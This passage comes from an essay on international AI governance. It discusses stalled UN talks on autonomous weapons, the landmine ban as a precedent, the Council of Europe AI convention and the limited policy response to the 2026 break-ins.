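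The layered design has also failed in the field closest to AI. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a framework with protocols, and its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on a text. At their review conference in November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that members settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They gave themselves until 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The consensus rule caused this failure, and an AI convention that copied it would probably fail in the same way.

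Governments can leave such a forum. In 1997 many of them, frustrated with the same convention, wrote a separate ban on landmines, which the United States, Russia and China did not join. A ban with those gaps can still protect people in the countries that join, but a limit on AI training without the United States or China would not cover the largest developers.

A binding AI treaty already exists in the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in 2024. Roberts and colleagues thought the draft promising but warned that ratification would be slow. The convention lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, and it sets no limit on which AI systems those companies may train.

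These are strong objections to any plan that would delay certifying ships and devices until a treaty is ready. They are weaker against a treaty on training, because existing bodies offer almost no alternative there, and they stall too. Chatham House expects durable rules only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging. The break-ins of 2026 were a mild test of that idea. The Hugging Face attack was followed within four months by a Security Council briefing, the channel between Washington and Beijing, and the Paris Declaration, which OpenAI signed. None of them requires a developer to do anything differently in its next test.
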